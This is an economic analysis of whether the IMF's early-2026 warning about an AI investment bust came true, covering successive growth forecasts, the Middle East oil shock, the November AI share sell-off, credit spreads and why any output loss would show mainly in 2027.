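The loss the IMF warned about had not happened by early December 2026, because most of its expected causes had not occurred. Companies spent more on AI than they had planned, credit was still cheap in the summer, and US technology shares reached a record in October. The IMF lowered its forecast for world growth, but mainly because of a war in the Middle East. AI shares fell sharply in November, too late to affect growth in 2026 much.

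The IMF had also warned that world growth depended on a few technology sectors. Events in 2026 supported that part of the warning, since AI spending kept growth close to forecast during an oil shock.

### Four forecasts in ten months

| IMF forecast | World growth in 2026, percent | World growth in 2027, percent | Assumed oil price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.2 | $62 |
| April | 3.1 | 3.2 | $82 |
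| July | 3.0 | 3.4 | $89 |
| October | 3.1 | 3.4 | $96 |

The economy had been doing well until the war broke out at the end of February. Gourinchas said in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Press Briefing* (2026) that 2025 had "ended on an upbeat note", thanks partly to the technology boom. In April the IMF called the war a "significant counterforce" to that boom and cut its growth forecast to 3.1 percent. It labelled this a reference forecast because events were moving too fast for its staff to settle on a consistent set of assumptions.

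The IMF measured the 0.4 percent loss against its October 2025 baseline, which already put 2026 growth at 3.1 percent. The cut of 0.2 percentage points to the 2026 growth forecast between January and October 2026 therefore doesn't show that half of the AI loss came true.

The IMF's estimate of the level of output in 2026 barely changed either. Between January and October, the IMF raised its estimate of growth in 2025 from 3.3 to 3.5 percent, but with 2024 output set at 100, the January and October figures both put 2026 output at 106.7.

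### How much was the war, and how much was AI?

The war's largest economic shock was the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimated that the closure by itself would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). But Gulf producers rerouted some of their oil, other countries pumped more, and importers ran down their stocks. The world also uses less oil per dollar of output than it used to. These factors reduced the estimated loss to about 0.3 points.

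Without the closure, the October forecast would have been about 3.4 percent, slightly above January's 3.3. The war can therefore explain the whole downgrade without any drag from AI. The 0.1-point difference is too small and too affected by rounding to be used to estimate AI's contribution, and January's forecast already included a good deal of AI investment.

Comparing each country's growth with its forecast better shows what AI added. In the first quarter, the world economy grew at an annual rate of 3.0 percent, against the 2.7 percent the IMF had forecast. Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware, beat their forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The other countries fell short by an average of 0.3 points. (These must be simple averages, which give China no more weight than a small country, because the world economy grew faster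 than expected.) South Korea buys much of its energy from the Middle East, yet it grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent when the IMF had expected 1.8 percent.

AI also seems to explain why the forecast rose in October even though the outlook for the war had worsened. In July, the IMF assumed that the strait would begin to reopen within weeks. By October, it expected no reopening until March 2027 and had cut Saudi Arabia's growth forecast by 5 points. It still raised its world forecast by 0.1 points, largely because of strong investment in AI infrastructure (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

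The figures for groups of countries fit that explanation. The forecast for advanced economies, which produce about 40 percent of world output at PPP, rose from 1.7 to 2.1 percent. The forecast for all other countries fell from 3.8 to 3.7 percent. The change in world growth is therefore

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10 points

The US forecast did not change, and the euro area's rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement must have come from smaller advanced economies, a group that includes Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea's forecast rose from 2.6 to 3.3 percent because of foreign demand for its semiconductors, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026).

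In August, Georgieva described the two forces as "a tug of war" (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026). Kurtenbach reported that 54 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth in April, but only 32 did by October.

AI spending in 2026 looks more like the IMF's upside scenario than its downside one. In its July forecast, the IMF assumed no special boost to productivity, so the gain came from companies buying equipment rather than from AI making other work more efficient.

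### Spending and credit before the autumn

AI investment was still rising in the third quarter, and the four largest cloud companies had raised their 2026 spending plans by roughly $90 billion since January.

The war tightened credit conditions in the spring, but they eased after early April. In July the IMF described corporate bond spreads as "historically tight", meaning investors were asking for unusually little extra interest. The scenario assumes that companies pay 50 to 100 basis points more to borrow throughout 2026, so its most important condition was not met for at least the first half of the year.

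Share prices also rose. More than 80 percent of S&P 500 companies beat earnings estimates in the first quarter, which kept the price-to-earnings ratio roughly constant at an already very high level. Markets with many AI companies, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, did better than others in the second quarter.

### The autumn sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5 percent, leaving it nearly 12 percent below that record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value that day. Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival AMD 17 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq closed at 24,315.

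The market stayed unsettled. The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4 percent on 25 November, during what The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) called a "weeks-long slide". The PHLX index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 4 December, Nvidia was down more than 7 percent during trading and the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

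That is only half a percent lower than on 5 November, so the index must have rallied between the bad days. It is also slightly higher than in mid-January, when the IMF published its warning and the index stood at roughly 23,500. People who had owned technology shares all year had lost most of their gains for 2026, but on average they were no poorer than at the time of the warning.

### Why did investors sell?

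The Democrats' win in the midterm elections set off the fall on 5 November, because investors feared it would lead to closer scrutiny of AI and slower construction of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors were already worried about how companies would pay for the data centres and whether the spending would earn a good return. By 4 December returns were again the main concern, and investors doubted that AI sales could cover the cost of the infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*.

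The IMF warned in January that AI might disappoint. Limits on construction are a different problem, because they would reduce AI investment however much computing power customers wanted, and they might make existing data centres more valuable. Investors do not seem to have made this distinction on 5 November, when they also sold shares in companies that already rent out AI computing power. Shares in one of them, CoreWeave, fell 12 percent.

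Some investors had to sell. Reuters reported that the losses led to margin calls, in which a lender tells someone who bought shares with borrowed money to put up more cash or sell. The IMF's model leaves out forced sales like these.

Georgieva said at the IMF's headquarters in Washington on 6 November that market swings would probably continue and would make central banks' work harder, according to the Thai site Posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026). She said central banks would have to take any slowdown in "the AI-driven growth impulse" into account while fighting "stubborn inflation", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*. She did not repeat the October estimate of what an AI bust would cost or say that a bust had begun.

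### Did the sell-off match the scenario?

| | IMF's financial layer | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | Modest fall, lasting two years | Nasdaq about 12 percent below its October record in early December |
| Corporate spreads | Up 50 basis points in advanced economies and China, 100 in other emerging markets, for two years | Historically tight in July; signs of strain at one AI firm in November |
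| AI investment | No separate cut | Rose through the third quarter |
| Central banks | Able to cut rates as inflation falls | Several already raising rates by July |

Technology shares fell far enough to fit the scenario. If the fall lasted and the rest of the market fell by less, US shares overall would show something like the "modest decline" that the IMF assumed. But most or all of the 0.4 percent loss in output probably comes from more expensive credit rather than from lower share prices.

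The evidence on credit from November is thin. Reuters reported that the price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which insure lenders against the company failing to repay, reached a record high. But CoreWeave is an AI company with a lot of debt, and lenders can worry about it without charging companies in other industries more. In the scenario, borrowing costs rise for those companies too, in every region.

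Investors also moved money into bonds. If they buy government bonds, the safe interest rate falls, and a company's borrowing rate may hardly change even though its spread over the safe rate is wider. In the dot-com bust, company borrowing rates even fell.

In the IMF's model, central banks cut rates when demand weakens, but in 2026 many of them were worried about energy prices. A credit squeeze could therefore do more harm than the IMF estimated. A slump in AI spending would reduce inflation somewhat, so central banks might at least stop raising rates, though that would help borrowers less than a cut.

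### Why would the damage show mainly in 2027?

Annual growth compares average output in one year with average output in the year before, so a shock that arrives in November can affect less than two of the twelve months in the 2026 average. If spreads had risen by 50 basis points everywhere on 5 November and stayed there, their 2026 average would have risen by only 8 basis points.

In an invented example, a credit squeeze lowers output by 0.2 percent in its first quarter, 0.4 percent in its second and 0.5 percent in each quarter after that. The average loss over the first four quarters is 0.4 percent, the same as the IMF's figure. If the same squeeze began partway through a calendar year, the loss for that year would be less than 0.4 percent.

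| | Squeeze starts in January 2026 | Squeeze starts in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of output in 2026, percent | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Loss of output in 2027, percent | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Effect on growth in 2026, points | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Effect on growth in 2027, points | −0.10 | −0.43 |

With the later start, almost all of the slowdown falls in 2027. The effect on 2026 would be too small to show in a forecast published to one decimal place.

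Household spending reacts even more slowly. On the two-year timetable that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found, a fall in November 2026 starts to affect shops and restaurants in early 2027. If the $2.5 trillion lost on 5 November never came back and Americans bore three-quarters of the loss, they would eventually spend about $60 billion a year less, or 0.2 percent of US GDP. But the full cut would not show up until the second half of 2028.

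Data centre projects also take time to cancel. Companies usually finish half-built sites and accept equipment they have already ordered. The capacity that UBS thought was at risk was not due until 2028.

The IMF's October forecast cannot include any of this, because its executive directors discussed the report on 28 September and its exchange-rate assumptions date from August. The OECD published a forecast on 4 December, after the worst of the November losses. It still expected world growth of 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in 2027, so its economists were not treating the sell-off as the start of a slump.

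### What would test the estimate?

The 0.4 percent is the gap between world output with the shock and without it, and economists can observe only one of the two. For most of 2026 they observed output without the shock, so growth of about 3.1 percent does not show that the IMF was wrong about the effect of a credit squeeze. Even growth of 2.7 percent would not have confirmed the estimate, because a worse oil shock could have had the same result.

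Even if the squeeze did happen, world growth would be a poor test, because it typically misses the forecast by about 1.6 points in either direction, judging by the IMF's October 2025 probabilities. To pick out an average effect of 0.4 points with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), economists would need about

(2 × 1.6 / 0.4)² = 64

similar shocks. There have not been that many AI corrections, and nobody should want them.

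Data closer to the mechanism would be more useful, starting with whether ordinary companies' borrowing spreads rose by 50 to 100 basis points and stayed high. If they rose by half as much, the predicted loss in output should also be halved, to about 0.2 percent. If only AI firms' spreads rose, the scenario has not happened and its estimate remains untested, however far the Nasdaq falls.

Where investment falls would also help identify the cause. If the IMF's model is right about a general credit squeeze, world investment should be around 2 percent below forecast in the first year, with declines even in countries and industries that have little to do with AI. A cut in AI orders would first reduce exports from Taiwan and South Korea, while a European furniture maker would carry on as before. Weak sales at American restaurants from early 2027 would instead suggest that shareholders were spending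 less because of their losses.

Growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next measures a shock late in the year better than annual growth does. In the example above, a squeeze starting in October lowers it by 0.2 points in 2026, four times the effect on annual growth. In July, the IMF forecast 2.9 percent on this measure, though this also depended on the strait reopening in the summer.

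For 2027, the natural comparison is the IMF's October 2026 growth forecast of 3.4 percent, made before the sell-off. Part of the recovery expected that year comes from oil shipments resuming in March. If the strait stays closed, growth could fall several tenths of a point short of the forecast for reasons unrelated to AI.
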